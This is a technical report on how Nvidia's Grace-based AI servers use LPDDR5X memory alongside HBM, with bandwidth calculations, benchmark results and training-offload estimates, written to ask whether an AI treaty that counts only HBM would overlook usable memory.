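# LPDDR5X and SOCAMM modules in AI servers, and what they mean for a treaty that counts only HBM

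## Memory types in an AI server and why HBM became the thing to count

LPDDR5X is a type of computer memory designed for phones and laptops, where a battery limits how much power a chip can draw. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, brought it into AI servers with its Grace processor, and it now also comes on small, replaceable server modules called SOCAMM2. In those servers it works alongside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a much faster type that sits right beside the AI chip. Some people who want governments to limit or monitor AI development would track AI hardware partly through HBM. A treaty that counted only HBM would leave out all LPDDR5X.

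A typical AI server contains two kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system, prepares data and coordinates the work. The GPU, or some other accelerator, does most of the arithmetic. Both use DRAM as working memory for the data they are currently processing.

### One kind of die, four kinds of memory

A dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) die is a small rectangle of silicon, cut from a wafer, with billions of cells that each store one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks, so the die has to refresh it many times a second, and the data disappears when the power goes off. LaPedus, in *High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Is Sold Out. So What's Next?*, describes DRAM as the main memory of computers and phones, used for quick, short-term access to data.

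Current memory dies hold similar amounts of data whatever product they go into. Micron's *Automotive LPDDR5X SDRAM*, a datasheet revised in June 2026, lists dies of 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes (GB). The graphics memory in a 2024 Micron product brief also uses 16-gigabit dies. Samsung (2026) sells twelve-layer HBM stacks of 24 to 36 GB, or 2 to 3 GB a layer. TechTarget's *What is high-bandwidth memory (HBM)?* describes HBM as an unconventional use of DRAM silicon rather than an entirely separate type of memory. The four types differ mainly in their packaging and their interface, meaning how many data connections they have and how fast each one runs.

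DDR5 is the ordinary memory in desktops and servers. Manufacturers mount its packaged dies on a long circuit board, called a module, that plugs into a socket. In *Navigating an Evolving Server Memory Market*, AMD expects these modules to remain the standard for general-purpose computing for years.

LPDDR5X (the "LP" stands for "low power") puts several dies in one flat package, which manufacturers usually solder to the board near the processor. The Micron part drives its data lines at half a volt or less. Semiconductor Engineering's *LPDDR* attributes the efficiency of this type of memory to such low voltages and to power states that let the memory slow down or refresh only part of itself. SOCAMM2 uses the same type of memory but mounts it differently.

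GDDR7 takes a third approach, with few data pins that run very fast. Each device has 32 pins running at 32 gigabits per second apiece. GDDR7 is usually used in graphics cards.

HBM has the most elaborate packaging. The manufacturer stacks eight, twelve or sixteen DRAM dies on top of a logic die and joins them with through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections that pass through the silicon. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that densely, so the stack and the processor sit together on an interposer, a thin wiring layer usually made of silicon. Each stack also has to sit against the processor's edge, so the length of that edge limits how many stacks a processor can have.

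HBM needs more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. Its vertical connections take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. According to Patel and colleagues, one SK Hynix DDR4 die packed 85% more bits into each square millimetre than the company's HBM3 die. Stacking wastes more silicon, because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack. Even if 99 bonds in 100 succeed, roughly one twelve-layer stack in eight fails.

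Yet HBM and the other types are made in the same factories. To convert an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, a manufacturer adds tools to etch and fill the vertical connections and to form the tiny solder bumps between layers. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take about 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply about 9% of DRAM bits. A wafer of HBM therefore yields about a third as many bits as a wafer of other DRAM.

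### Capacity and bandwidth

A memory's capacity is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth is how much data it can deliver each second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because buying more memory often raises both.

Micron's LPDDR5X package shows that capacity can increase without bandwidth increasing. The four-die version holds 8 GB and the eight-die version holds 16 GB. Both have 64 data pins, each running at up to 9.6 gigabits per second, so both deliver up to 76.8 GB/s. At that rate, reading the entire contents takes about a tenth of a second for the smaller version and a fifth of a second for the larger one.

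The arithmetic behind such figures is short:

bandwidth in GB/s = number of data pins × gigabits per second per pin ÷ 8

The LPDDR5X package therefore has a bandwidth of 64 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 76.8 GB/s. Samsung's HBM4 stack, which went into mass production in February 2026, has 2,048 data pins at 11.7 gigabits per second each, so its bandwidth is 2,048 × 11.7 ÷ 8 = 2,995 GB/s, or about 3.0 terabytes per second (TB/s).

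One HBM4 stack thus delivers as much bandwidth as 39 of the LPDDR5X packages. Almost all of that advantage comes from having 32 times as many pins, since each pin is only about a fifth faster. HBM has relied on a large number of pins since the beginning. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the first generation, from 2013, with 1,024 pins at 1 gigabit per second each.

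A designer could in principle reach 3 TB/s with 39 LPDDR5X packages, but the processor would then need nearly 2,500 data connections across a circuit board. With 16 GB packages, the set would hold 624 GB, compared with at most 36 GB for the twelve-layer HBM4 stack. LPDDR5X therefore provides far more capacity per unit of bandwidth than HBM does.

AI work strains both memory bandwidth and capacity. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, so the processors increasingly wait for data. Faster memory alone is not enough, because large models also have to fit in it. An expert interviewed by Scientific American said the capacity available close to the processor was one or two orders of magnitude below what growing models need.

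### The four types compared

The table below gives figures for one DDR5 module, one LPDDR5X package, one GDDR7 package and one HBM4 stack. The DDR5 row and three of the energy figures come from what Ma and Patterson call a ballpark comparison. Energy per bit, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), is a device's power divided by the bits it moves each second. Ma and Patterson's HBM4 stack, for instance, draws 40 watts and moves about 13.1 trillion bits a second, so it uses about 3 picojoules a bit. Their figure for low-power memory is for LPDDR5, the slightly older version of LPDDR5X. The GDDR7 energy figure is Micron's, from 2024, and the upper end of the GDDR7 range comes from Wccftech's *Micron Confirms 24Gb GDDR7 Modules With 36 Gbps Speeds*. For HBM4, Micron rates its stacks at over 2.8 TB/s and Samsung gives a maximum of 3.3 TB/s.

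| Type | Bandwidth per device | Capacity per device | Energy per bit | Price relative to DDR5 | Usual products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 51 GB/s | 64 GB | about 29 pJ | 1 | Desktops, general-purpose servers |
| LPDDR5X | 77 GB/s | 8 or 16 GB | about 7 pJ | no separate figure | Phones, thin laptops, cars; now some AI servers |
| GDDR7 | 128 to 144 GB/s | 2 or 3 GB | 4.5 pJ | no separate figure | Graphics cards |
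| HBM4 | 2.8 to 3.3 TB/s | 24 to 36 GB | about 3 pJ | about 1 for HBM in mid-2026; HBM3E was earlier 4 to 5 | AI accelerators, supercomputers |

The energy column slightly overstates LPDDR5X's advantage over DDR5, because the DDR5 module in the comparison holds 64 GB and the LPDDR5 module only 16 GB, and idle dies draw power too. Four of the LPDDR5 modules would hold the same 64 GB and draw the same 12 watts, but they would deliver four times the bandwidth, which is a real gain for a server designer with a fixed power budget.

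Per watt, the HBM4 stack provides about two and a half times the bandwidth of the LPDDR5 module but less than a quarter of the capacity. A designer with limited power therefore has good reason to use HBM for the data the processor reads constantly and LPDDR for most of the rest.

HBM used to be much more expensive than other DRAM. TrendForce (2025) put HBM3E at four to five times the price of server DDR5 before the DRAM shortage of late 2025, and forecast that the gap would narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026. It closed faster than that. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM, although it costs roughly three times as much to make. (TechInsights treats conventional DRAM as one group, hence the two gaps in the table.) According to TrendForce, DDR5 server modules had already overtaken HBM in revenue per wafer in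 the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects manufacturers to divide their wafers between HBM and other DRAM based on HBM prices, and expects HBM contract prices to rise several-fold in 2027. This is awkward for a treaty that counts only HBM, because the share of DRAM it counts depends on these prices and can shift within a year for reasons unrelated to AI policy.

### Why verification proposals look at HBM

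HBM appeals to people who want to verify AI agreements because very few companies can make it. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts the combined share of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron at 97% of HBM wafer production. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026) locates the complex manufacturing in a handful of facilities in East Asia, few enough that inspectors could plausibly watch them all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposed international agreements, cites the three HBM makers as one reason monitoring chip production is feasible. The memory makers also produce HBM separately from the processors and ship it for later packaging, so inspectors could count the stacks before they go into AI chips.

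HBM is also attractive to count because it has few uses outside AI. Some goes into scientific supercomputers, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes it as produced almost exclusively for AI applications. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. Counting those dies would therefore mean separating AI chips from a far larger number of phone and PC chips, a problem that barely arises with HBM. Every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, also uses HBM in its products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accordingly treats a large amount of HBM as one way to recognise an AI chip and suggests monitoring HBM production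 as an early step.

Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. According to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, the same three companies make more than 90% of all DRAM, so a small number of makers is no reason to prefer HBM to LPDDR5X. HBM does differ in its narrow use and small volume, but the narrow use is due more to the market than to the technology. The first product with HBM, in 2015, was an AMD graphics card mainly for video games. More companies may also start making HBM. AI Frontiers estimates, with high uncertainty, that Chinese manufacturers could produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022.

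No AI treaty that counts memory is in force. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, but it does so under national export rules that have their own legal definition of HBM. According to the draft treaty's text, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and all eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten review are proposals. The HBM-only count is also a proposal, and it can be tested against the hardware that companies install.

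*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (Wang, Mahar and colleagues, 2024) measured the performance of an Nvidia GH200, which joins one Grace CPU to one GPU. The GPU had 96 gibibytes of HBM3, and the CPU had 480 gibibytes of LPDDR5X (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). An HBM-only count would therefore include only one-sixth of the machine's memory capacity, though that sixth is the faster memory. This example leaves open how much memory lies outside HBM across all AI hardware, by capacity and by bandwidth, and whether someone could use that memory to train or run models that a treaty forbids.

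## 2021 to 2025: LPDDR5X enters Nvidia's servers with Grace, Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell

Nvidia announced the Grace CPU, its first for data centres, on 12 April 2021 and planned to ship it in 2023. Nvidia's AI servers had typically used AMD CPUs until then, and Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Unveils Grace*, described the connection between those CPUs and the GPUs as a bottleneck. The GPUs exchanged data with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection, but had to use PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for add-in cards, to reach the CPU and its memory. For the A100, Nvidia's leading GPU at the time, PCIe carried about 64 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia promised more than 900 GB/s between Grace and a GPU.

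Nvidia had once solved this problem by working with IBM, whose POWER9 CPU included NVLink. IBM left NVLink out of the next generation, so Nvidia built its own CPU around cores licensed from Arm.

The faster connection would also give the GPU a second pool of memory. Smith called memory capacity the primary constraint on large neural networks. Nvidia therefore intended the LPDDR5X in Grace as extra memory for the GPU from the start, and a count of only HBM leaves it out.

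In its press release, Nvidia (2021) promised ten times the performance of the fastest servers at the time on the most complex AI work. According to Smith, Nvidia projected that 64 modules, each with a Grace and an A100, would train a trillion-parameter model in three days instead of a month. Nvidia could not yet test this because no Grace chip existed.

### Why Nvidia chose LPDDR5X

Nvidia had already used older versions of LPDDR, a type of phone memory, in its Parker (2016) and Xavier (2018) processors, with bandwidths of 60 and 137 GB/s respectively. For Grace, it aimed for at least 500 GB/s and planned to put the memory right next to the CPU, where the short wires would save energy.

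At the 2022 Hot Chips conference, Evans's *NVIDIA Grace* compared the three kinds of memory that Nvidia could have attached to the CPU. All the figures in the table are Nvidia's. HBM2e was an HBM generation of the time.

| | HBM2e, 4 stacks | DDR5, 8 channels | LPDDR5X, 32 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 64 GB | up to 4 TB | up to 512 GB |
| Bandwidth | up to 1.8 TB/s | up to 358 GB/s | up to 546 GB/s |
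| Power per GB/s (LPDDR5X = 1) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Cost per GB (LPDDR5X = 1) | more than 3 | 1 | 1 |

Nvidia (2023) wrote in a whitepaper on Grace that LPDDR5X provided up to 53% more bandwidth than eight-channel DDR5, at a similar cost and one-eighth of the power per GB/s. HBM2e would have cost more than three times as much per gigabyte as LPDDR5X and offered one-eighth of the capacity. The whitepaper does not mention that DDR5 could have provided eight times the capacity of LPDDR5X. Nvidia gave up that capacity for more bandwidth and lower power.

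The speed of the link to the GPU, which Evans mentions in the comparison, also helps to explain the choice of LPDDR5X. The link carries 450 GB/s in each direction, so a GPU could have used only a quarter of the bandwidth of CPU memory made of HBM2e. Eight channels of DDR5 would have been too slow to fill the link, while LPDDR5X was slightly faster than the link.

The cost argument has aged less well, since the price gap between HBM and conventional DRAM had almost closed by mid-2026.

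Anjam (2025), in *Low-Power (LP) DDR memory in Datacenters*, checked Nvidia's power claim on a Grace Hopper system, which joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU. With equal numbers of reads and writes, the LPDDR5X delivered 293 GB/s on 19.9 watts, while DDR5 in a comparison system delivered 215 GB/s on 86.5 watts. LPDDR5X therefore provided 36% more bandwidth, compared with the 53% Nvidia claimed, and needed about one-sixth of the power per GB/s, a smaller saving than Nvidia's one-eighth.

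Memory draws only part of a server's power, so the saving for the whole machine is much smaller. Micron's *Low-Power (LP) Memory in the Data Center* reports 10% better performance per watt for a complete Grace Hopper system running a small language model. Micron sells LPDDR5X, so it has little reason to understate the benefit.

On a current product page, Nvidia puts the power of Grace's memory at one-fifth that of DDR memory, which is consistent with the earlier figure of one-eighth. The one-eighth figure is power per GB/s, and Grace delivers about 1.5 times the bandwidth, so its memory draws about one-fifth as much power in total.

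### How Grace's memory works

Grace has 32 memory channels, which are separate paths between the CPU and its memory. Each channel is 16 bits wide, so there are 512 data pins in all. Nvidia's figure of 546 GB/s implies that each pin runs at about 8.5 gigabits per second:

512 × 8.53 ÷ 8 = 546 GB/s

The products Nvidia sells have slightly less capacity and bandwidth than Evans's maximums of 512 GB and 546 GB/s. Nvidia's *Which one-socket server CPUs solve memory capacity for retrieval GPU nodes?* lists a single Grace with 120, 240 or 480 GB of LPDDR5X, and up to 512 GB/s for the two smaller versions. The largest capacity and the highest bandwidth are each one-sixteenth below Evans's figures, which suggests that Grace sets aside a sixteenth of its memory for error correction.

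Some Grace CPUs also run their memory more slowly. The Grace Hopper system that Micron tested ran at 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, or about 410 GB/s in total. If error correction takes a sixteenth of that, about 384 GB/s is left for data. The usual figure for Grace, about 500 GB/s, is therefore closer to a maximum than to a typical value.

Error correction matters more in a server than in a phone, because a server holds far more memory and may run a single job for weeks. The memory system stores extra bits with the data and uses them to find and repair flipped bits. *Solution for Excessive Memory Overheads* (Grunzke, 2025), a presentation from Microsoft's cloud division, compares how DDR5 and Grace do this. On a typical DDR5 server module, each 512-bit read comes from eight memory chips, and two more chips supply 128 bits of correction data. That is enough to recover all the data even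 if a whole chip fails, a level of protection called chipkill.

Grace reads the same 512 bits from only four chips, with no extra chips for error correction. If one chip fails, a quarter of the data is lost. Grunzke estimates that full chipkill protection would require 50% more memory and calls that overhead unacceptable. But Grunzke also calls the existing design's failure rate unacceptable, even when the CPU can use the correction bits stored inside each memory die.

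Repairs are also harder because Nvidia solders the memory beside the CPU, so a technician cannot simply replace a faulty module. According to the whitepaper, Grace "employs a novel provisioning and error detection technique" that removes any need to replace failed memory in the field. "Provisioning" suggests that Grace holds some memory in reserve and switches to it when other parts fail, but Nvidia does not explain the technique.

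Nvidia and Grunzke could both be right, because a server could keep running without replacement parts and still crash too often for a cloud company. Neither gives failure counts from Grace servers in use, and Grunzke was presenting Microsoft's own error-correcting code as a remedy, although Microsoft licenses it free of charge. LPDDR5X would spread less widely in data centres if companies could not repair or trust the designs that use it.

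### How the GPU uses the CPU's memory

Nvidia sells Grace mainly in pairs of processors that it calls superchips. One version joins two Graces and has no GPU. Nvidia's 2022 announcement of that version, reprinted by AIwire (2022), lists 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) lists 240, 480 or 960 GB of LPDDR5X and a limit of 500 watts for processors and memory together. Grace Hopper, or GH200, is the most important version for AI.

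The link inside a superchip is NVLink-C2C, short for "chip-to-chip". Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*, break down its speed. Each chip has ten links, each link has nine data signals, and each signal carries 40 gigabits per second:

10 × 9 × 40 ÷ 8 = 450 GB/s in each direction

Nvidia usually adds the two directions together and advertises 900 GB/s. A GPU that only reads from CPU memory gets at most half of that.

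The PCIe connection in a comparable server of the same period carries 64 GB/s each way, so NVLink-C2C is about seven times as fast. Reading all 480 GB of a Grace CPU's memory would take at least 1.1 seconds over NVLink-C2C and 7.5 seconds over PCIe. According to Nvidia's technical description of Grace Hopper, the link uses 1.3 picojoules per bit, less than a fifth of what PCIe uses.

Besides speed, the designs differ in how the CPU and GPU find data in memory. Programs refer to data by virtual addresses, which the computer translates into physical locations. It divides memory into blocks called pages and keeps a page table that lists the physical location of each one. In a PCIe server, the CPU and GPU have separate page tables. If a GPU program uses the address of ordinary CPU data that is missing from the GPU's table, the access fails. Programmers therefore have to copy data to the GPU before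 the GPU uses it, or rely on software that moves whole pages on demand.

On Grace Hopper, the CPU and GPU can share one page table. Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, trace what happens when a GPU program reads data that sits in LPDDR5X:

1. The GPU looks for the data in its caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data.
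2. If the data is not there, the GPU checks a list of recent address translations for the physical location.
3. If the list has no entry, the GPU sends a request over NVLink-C2C to a unit in the Grace CPU, which finds the location in the shared page table.
4. The GPU fetches the data over the link, in pieces as small as 128 bytes, and keeps a copy in its cache.

The page stays in LPDDR5X, and the hardware keeps the two processors' caches consistent, so neither works from an outdated copy. The program needs no special instructions for this.

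By default, new data goes into the memory of whichever processor accesses it first. Hardware counters then track how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory. After 256 accesses, the GPU alerts the driver software, which may then move the pages into HBM.

GPUs in other superchips can also use a Grace CPU's memory. According to Nvidia, NVLink switches can connect up to 256 Grace Hopper superchips so that every GPU can address all the HBM and LPDDR5X, up to 150 TB in total.

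### What researchers measured on Grace Hopper

Before it had working chips, Nvidia simulated how fast each processor could access data in the LPDDR5X. Evans reported 505 to 536 GB/s for the CPU and 407 to 506 GB/s for the GPU. Three academic teams later tested real machines and measured speeds not far below these.

Schieffer and colleagues ran STREAM, a standard benchmark that times simple operations on long lists of numbers, on a GH200 with 480 GB of LPDDR5X and 96 GB of HBM3. The CPU reached 486 GB/s from its LPDDR5X, out of a theoretical 500 GB/s, and the GPU reached 3.4 TB/s from its HBM, out of a theoretical 4 TB/s. In a separate test of the link between the two chips, copies ran at 375 GB/s from CPU to GPU and 297 GB/s from GPU to CPU.

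In *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture*, Li, Wang and Liu (2025) describe a tool they built to move matrix calculations in scientific programs from the CPU to the GPU. To see how the tool should place data, they ran the STREAM memory benchmark from both processors on a GH200 with 120 GB of LPDDR5X. The GPU accessed the LPDDR5X at 465 to 475 GB/s, slightly faster than the CPU did, at 418 to 446 GB/s. The CPU accessed the HBM at only 142 to 146 GB/s.

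The STREAM result of 475 GB/s can exceed the link's 450 GB/s rating because that rating is for one direction. STREAM both reads and writes, so the total counts traffic going both ways at once.

Khalilov and colleagues ran their own test programs on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer whose nodes each have four GH200s, and averaged ten runs of each test. The GPU read LPDDR5X at 93% of the link's limit, or about 420 GB/s, and wrote to it at 84%. The CPU read HBM at 53% of the limit, or about 240 GB/s. That is well above what Li and colleagues found, perhaps because Khalilov and colleagues hand-tuned their CPU code. In both studies, though, the GPU accessed the CPU's memory faster than the CPU accessed the GPU's, and the GPU's access is what matters for running AI models.

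The team on Alps also found that the CPU and GPU have to share the LPDDR5X's roughly 500 GB/s of bandwidth when both use it, and that programs can slow down drastically depending on which memory holds their data. The researchers multiplied pairs of 4 GB matrices, the kind of calculation that dominates AI work, using 16-bit numbers. With both matrices in HBM, the GPU performed 612 trillion operations per second. Moving one matrix to LPDDR5X cut that to fewer than 60 trillion, and moving both cut it to 36 trillion, about one-seventeenth as fast as with HBM alone.

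### What researchers measured on Grace Blackwell

*Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports tests of the GB200, the successor to Grace Hopper. The researchers controlled where the data was at the start of each test to time each route separately. They used one of the machine's Blackwell GPUs, ran most tests 25 times after five warm-up rounds, and reported the median. They ran the same tests on a GH200 for comparison.

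| Test | GH200 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU uses data in its own HBM | 3,165 GB/s | 3,963 GB/s |
| GPU uses data in CPU memory directly | 345 GB/s | 304 GB/s |
| Program copies data from CPU to GPU memory | 130 GB/s | 211 GB/s |
| Program copies data from GPU to CPU memory | 67 GB/s | 193 GB/s |
| System moves pages to the GPU in advance | 42 GB/s | 115 GB/s |
| System moves pages to the CPU in advance | 18 GB/s | 75 GB/s |
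| System moves pages only when the GPU first needs them | 9.9 GB/s | 14.1 GB/s |

The GB200's GPU accessed CPU memory at 7.7% of the speed of its own HBM. This route was about 12% slower than on the older machine, although every other route was faster. Graddon and colleagues could not identify the cause of the slowdown.

Their direct-access figures are also well below the 420 to 475 GB/s that other teams found on Grace Hopper. Slower memory may be part of the reason. A Grace running its memory at the speed Micron reported has a peak bandwidth of about 384 GB/s, and 345 GB/s would be 90% of that. Differences in method matter too. Copies to the GPU on a GH200 ran at 130 GB/s in this study and 375 GB/s in Schieffer and colleagues' study. Comparing HBM with LPDDR5X within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing speeds across studies.

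The 14.1 GB/s in the last row was measured with "managed memory", an older Nvidia software system that moves pages between the processors automatically. Most of the time goes into handling each missing page, updating the page tables and moving the data, so the figure is a poor measure of the speed of LPDDR5X itself. Once the pages were in HBM, the same program ran at about 4,500 to 4,600 GB/s, as fast as if the data had been there all along. A hint that the data should preferably stay near the GPU made almost no difference (14.4 GB/s), because it did not move any pages in advance. A different hint, that the GPU would access the data, raised the speed to 272 GB/s.

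Scattered data reduced useful bandwidth further. When the program used only one number in every 1,024, HBM delivered 68 GB/s of useful data, down from 4,585 GB/s. Managed memory delivered 0.01 GB/s when the GPU first accessed it, because the system still had to handle large pages to obtain a few useful bytes.

Another test covered the case that matters most for large AI models, where the data does not fit in HBM. The researchers gave the GPU increasingly large data sets in managed memory and moved as much as possible into HBM beforehand. The GB200 ran at about 4,700 GB/s until the data reached 90% of the GPU's memory capacity. Its speed fell to 2,385 GB/s at 105% and 968 GB/s at 125%. The GH200 showed the same pattern, falling from about 3,200 GB/s to 1,180 and then 424 GB/s. A GPU can work on more data than its HBM holds, but exceeding that limit by a quarter reduced its speed by about four-fifths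 in this test. Software written for a particular model may lose less speed because it can choose what to move and when.

The researchers also asked when it is worth copying data into HBM rather than reading it from CPU memory. In this test the CPU updated 1 gibibyte of data, and the GPU then went through it one or more times. The total time follows a simple formula:

time = fixed cost + number of GPU passes × cost per pass

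With copying, the fixed cost was 60.07 milliseconds and each pass took 0.415 milliseconds. Without it, the fixed cost was 55.09 milliseconds but each pass took 5.119. The two options take equally long when

number of passes = (60.07 − 55.09) ÷ (5.119 − 0.415) ≈ 1.06

Reading directly from CPU memory is therefore faster only if the GPU uses the data once. Copying took 60.9 milliseconds and direct reading 65.3 with two passes, and 73 and 219 milliseconds with 32 passes. For data sets of at least 16 mebibytes, the formula correctly predicted the fastest method in all 20 cases the researchers checked.

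These results favour using LPDDR5X to store data and HBM to hold whatever the GPU is working on. That limits how far LPDDR5X can replace HBM in these machines, but a GPU can still make good use of the uncounted LPDDR5X if the software moves data at the right time.

### From Grace Hopper to GB200 and GB300

In a GB200 superchip, one Grace serves two Blackwell GPUs instead of one Hopper GPU, so the two GPUs share its bandwidth. The maximum LPDDR5X stayed at 480 GB, so the maximum per GPU fell from 480 to 240 GB. The reference page *NVIDIA Grace CPU* lists 384 GB of HBM3E for the superchip, or 192 GB per GPU. Graddon and colleagues' programs could use about 185 gibibytes on each GPU, which fits that figure.

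Nvidia sells these superchips mainly in the NVL72 rack, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs into one system. The GB300 version keeps the Grace CPU but has newer GPUs with more HBM. Lenovo lists 20.7 TB of HBM3E and up to 17.3 TB of LPDDR5X for its GB300 rack. These totals work out to 288 GB of HBM3E per GPU and up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X per Grace CPU.

The table below compares the three generations. The GH200's HBM figures come from Khalilov and colleagues, who list two versions. The GB200 rack totals are the superchip figures multiplied by 36.

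| | GH200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per Grace | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| HBM per superchip | 96 or 144 GB | 384 GB | 576 GB |
| LPDDR5X per superchip | up to 480 GB | up to 480 GB | up to 480 GB |
| HBM per NVL72 rack | not sold as NVL72 | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB |
| LPDDR5X per NVL72 rack | not sold as NVL72 | up to 17.3 TB | up to 17.3 TB |

The gap in bandwidth is much wider. Each Grace provides about 384 to 512 GB/s, depending on its memory speed, so the 36 Graces in a rack provide 14 to 18 TB/s. In Graddon and colleagues' tests, a single Blackwell GPU reached at most 4.8 TB/s from its HBM. At that rate, the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack would together read their HBM at nearly 350 TB/s. The hardware's theoretical maximum is higher.

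Nvidia had considered a bigger change to the memory in GB300. TweakTown's *Micron and NVIDIA collaborate on new modular LPDDR5X memory solution* links the superchip to SOCAMM, Nvidia's first replaceable LPDDR5X module for servers, but in Lenovo's GB300 rack the LPDDR5X is still built in with the Grace processor.

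## How training and inference use the LPDDR5X beside the GPU

The GPU works much faster from HBM than from LPDDR5X, so the value of the LPDDR5X to an AI developer depends on how much of a model's data can stay in it until the GPU needs that data. Keeping part of the data in CPU memory this way is called offloading. Developers can usually offload most of the data in training, but much less in inference (running a finished model).

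### What training keeps in memory

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them in steps, using text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each step, the GPU runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and compares the model's predictions with the real text. It then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change (the backward pass), and a program called the optimizer changes the weights.

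Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperOffload*, count 16 bytes of memory per parameter for this process, plus the activations.

| Data | What it is | Bytes per parameter | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | 2 | HBM |
| Gradients | How each weight should change, judging by the latest batch | 2 | HBM at first, then LPDDR5X |
| Optimizer states | A more precise copy of each weight and two running averages based on its past gradients | 12 | LPDDR5X |
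| Activations | Results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs | Depends on the amount of text | HBM |

The optimizer states take up three-quarters of the 16 bytes. They are used only once per step, with very little arithmetic on each number, so the CPU can run the optimizer. The states then stay in the CPU's memory, and the link to the GPU carries only gradients to the CPU and updated weights back.

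Larger batches reduce the relative overhead of this arrangement, because the work in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of tokens, while the optimizer updates the same number of weights regardless of batch size.

Activations can take more memory than the rest of the training data when a model trains on long sequences. According to Lian and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer states, but 2 TB for activations if it trains on a sequence of a million tokens. It can then make sense to keep even the weights in LPDDR5X and send them to the GPU piece by piece, which leaves more HBM for activations.

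Whether the link can deliver weights fast enough depends on the batch size. In the forward pass, each 2-byte weight is used in about two operations per token, so a batch with more tokens gives the GPU more computing to do for each weight transferred. Lian and colleagues calculate that, with a 450 GB/s link and no overlap between transfers and computing, a GH200 needs a batch of at least four 1,024-token sequences to spend more than 60% of its time computing.

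### A 30-billion-parameter model on one GB200 superchip

Training a model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter takes 30 × 16 = 480 GB before activations, more than the 384 GB of HBM in a GB200 superchip. The optimizer states account for 12 of those 16 bytes, or 30 × 12 = 360 GB, and fit in the superchip's LPDDR5X, which holds up to 480 GB. Moving them there leaves 120 GB of weights and gradients in HBM, with 264 GB free for activations. If each of the two GPUs kept a full copy of the weights and gradients, the copies would take 240 GB and still fit in HBM.

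The offloading adds three jobs to each training step:

1. The GPUs send 60 GB of gradients to the CPU. At the link's limit of 450 GB/s in one direction, this takes 0.13 seconds.
2. The CPU reads 360 GB of optimizer states and writes 360 GB back. At 500 GB/s, this takes 1.4 seconds.
3. The CPU sends 60 GB of updated weights to the GPUs, which takes another 0.13 seconds.

Real hardware is slower than these limits. Lian and colleagues measured 0.608 seconds for their own optimizer program to update 8 billion parameters on a Grace CPU. At that rate, 30 billion would take about 2.3 seconds, bringing the total for all three jobs to about 2.5 seconds. Transfers can also be slower than 450 GB/s. Copies from one GPU to CPU memory ran at 193 GB/s in the Grace Blackwell tests, and at that speed the gradients would take 0.31 seconds.

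The computing takes much longer. Training needs about six calculations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A step with a million tokens therefore needs

6 × 30 billion × 1 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations

*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists a peak of 2,500 trillion 16-bit calculations per second for a B200, the GPU in this superchip. Two B200s together peak at 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, or 5 PFLOP/s. Training software never reaches the peak, and at 40% of it the step takes 90 seconds. That percentage is a reasonable assumption for a superchip, since Lian and colleagues reached about 24% of the GPU's peak with a 5-billion-parameter model and 55% with very long sequences.

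The table shows how the result changes with batch size. It assumes that the GPUs are idle while the CPU works and that they stay at 40% of their peak, although very small batches would probably lower that percentage.

| Tokens per step | Computing on the GPUs | Transfers and optimizer | Offloading's share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 90 s | 2.5 s | 3% |
| 100,000 | 9 s | 2.5 s | 22% |
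| 28,000 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 s | 2.5 s | 74% |

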